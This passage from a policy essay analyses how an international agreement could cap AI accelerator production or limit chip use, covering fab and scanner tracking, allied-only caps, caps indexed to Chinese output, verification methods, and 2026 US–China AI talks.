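The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, each inspection would need the Executive Council's consensus, so China could veto one on its own territory. A veto would raise American suspicions without revealing what was inside the building.

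Tracking scanners is probably the best method for now. ASML should have records of where it delivered its machines, and its engineers work in Chinese fabs full time. Inspectors could use the records and the engineers' knowledge to account for each scanner. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend tracking equipment as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Tracking will become harder if Aishengna sells many scanners, since no foreign company will have records of them. A ban on ASML's servicing would also deprive other governments of a useful source of information before an agreement began.

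An undeclared fab as large as SMIC's advanced ones would therefore be very hard to hide for at least the rest of this decade. Underreporting accelerator production at a declared fab seems a more likely violation, and inspectors are better placed to catch it.

### Whether China would accept a limit while behind

China has a reason to refuse a cap, since a limit based on today's production would keep it behind. But a strict cap would hold back the leader much more than the follower. If Nvidia could make only a tenth of its 2026 output and China's quota equalled Huawei's 2026 output, Huawei's share of the two companies' combined computing power would rise from under 4% to 28%. China would also get a veto over the whole agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

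China would still give up growth by joining. Outside the agreement, it could match that capped output between 2028 and 2031, so it would probably demand a quota that rose toward equality. Washington would find that hard to accept while so far ahead. China's bargaining position should also improve as CXMT makes more HBM, which gives Beijing a reason to wait and makes an early settlement more attractive to Washington.

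Fear of superintelligence could change both governments' calculations. Scher and colleagues are counting on this, but they write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development.

### Capping allied output without China

An allied cap wouldn't need China's consent, and its members could build on their existing controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggested that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and security preserved the American lead. The United States could then regulate frontier AI through its own laws, at least in the short term.

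The United States already has the restrictions on China, but not the cap. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. That week the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. An allied cap would need both restrictions, because otherwise Chinese developers could buy or rent part of the limited supply.

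An allied cap would slow the allies while China continued, and MIRI thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient. Chinese production would undermine the cap from the start if it were set at a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, but probably wouldn't catch up with a cap set at half that output before 2030. An allied cap could therefore work for a few years if it was loose and the allies kept HBM scarce in China, but it could not prevent a forbidden training run there.

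Tighter controls might also make later cooperation harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the latest American chip restrictions to test the truce with China.

### Letting the cap rise with China's output

The allies could keep China from overtaking them by tying their limit to its production. For example, they could allow themselves four times Huawei's output. At Huawei's 2026 output, the limit would start at 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of what Nvidia makes now. The allies' chipmakers and voters might tolerate this limit for longer than a fixed one, and China would gain less from expanding because the allies would expand too.

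The weakness is that the holdout would control how fast the cap rose. If Huawei made 3 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the allies could make 12 million, but if it made 12 million, they could make 48 million, about twice Nvidia's uncapped output in 2026. In that case, the agreement would preserve the allies' lead without slowing AI development much.

The allies would also be working from old and uncertain figures. If their limit is r times the holdout's measured output, that output multiplies by g every year, and the measurement is d years old, then

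$$\text{holdout's output as a share of the limit} = \frac{g^d}{r}$$

With a fourfold limit, the share should be 25%. If Huawei's output doubles every year and the figures are a year old, the actual share is 50%. Errors in the figures could push it higher still, and published figures for Huawei's 2025 production differ by a factor of four.

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 had a similar problem, and it let its members exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000 because they suspected Japan, which had not signed, of building larger ones. Japan's new battleships turned out to be over 60,000 tons.

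To raise production quickly, the allies would also have to keep spare fabs, memory lines and packaging plants ready. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent this excess capacity, because any member could use it for a breakout. The draft would instead let its technical body immediately lower the limits on training runs and unmonitored clusters for 30 days, and the Executive Council could then extend the change. MIRI mentions developments in non-member states as one reason to lower the limits. Stricter limits reduce what members can do with their chips, but they don't restrain the holdout.

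### Limiting what people do with chips

An agreement could instead let companies make as many accelerators as they liked, provided nobody used them for forbidden training. This would be easier for China to accept, because SMIC and Huawei could keep growing. It would also let people run existing AI models and use the chips for science or medicine.

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips. The operator could record every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on a computer both sides trust. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links inside it and a slower link to the outside that could carry a model's answers but not support efficient training across many groups. A secure processor attached to each chip could also check the chip's work automatically. They thought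 one version of this processor would take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips.

They expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips immediately, but rerunning jobs requires a computer that neither government could tamper with or use to steal secrets. Better ways of training across distant data centres would also make slow connections less of an obstacle. If verification failed, the operator could still turn the chips off, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a reliable last resort once the chips are in monitored facilities.

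However, limits on use don't remove the need to monitor fabs. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. If China's fabs were outside the agreement, inspectors wouldn't know where their chips went, so they couldn't check how anyone used them. Unlimited production would also make a breakout more dangerous. In the earlier example, the state leaving the agreement would have 5 million monitored H100-equivalents after five years of production at full capacity, compared with 500,000 at a tenth of capacity.

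An agreement meant to prevent every forbidden training run needs limits on how chips are used, because existing chips are already enough for one such run. A production cap could support those limits by keeping the stock of chips small. Both the cap and the limits on use depend on China's participation.

### US–China talks after Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI safety, but the public accounts of their talks don't mention a production cap. President Trump and President Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its planned work includes sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts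 about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes the two approaches as contrasting. Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but Xinhua doesn't mention this. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

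An incident channel and shared testing methods resemble the early confidence-building steps in the staged plan by Scher and colleagues. Mutual monitoring of fabs would require far more trust, and Trump's opposition to global regulation makes it unlikely to happen soon. AsiaOne reports that the presidents will next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are expected to be a main subject.
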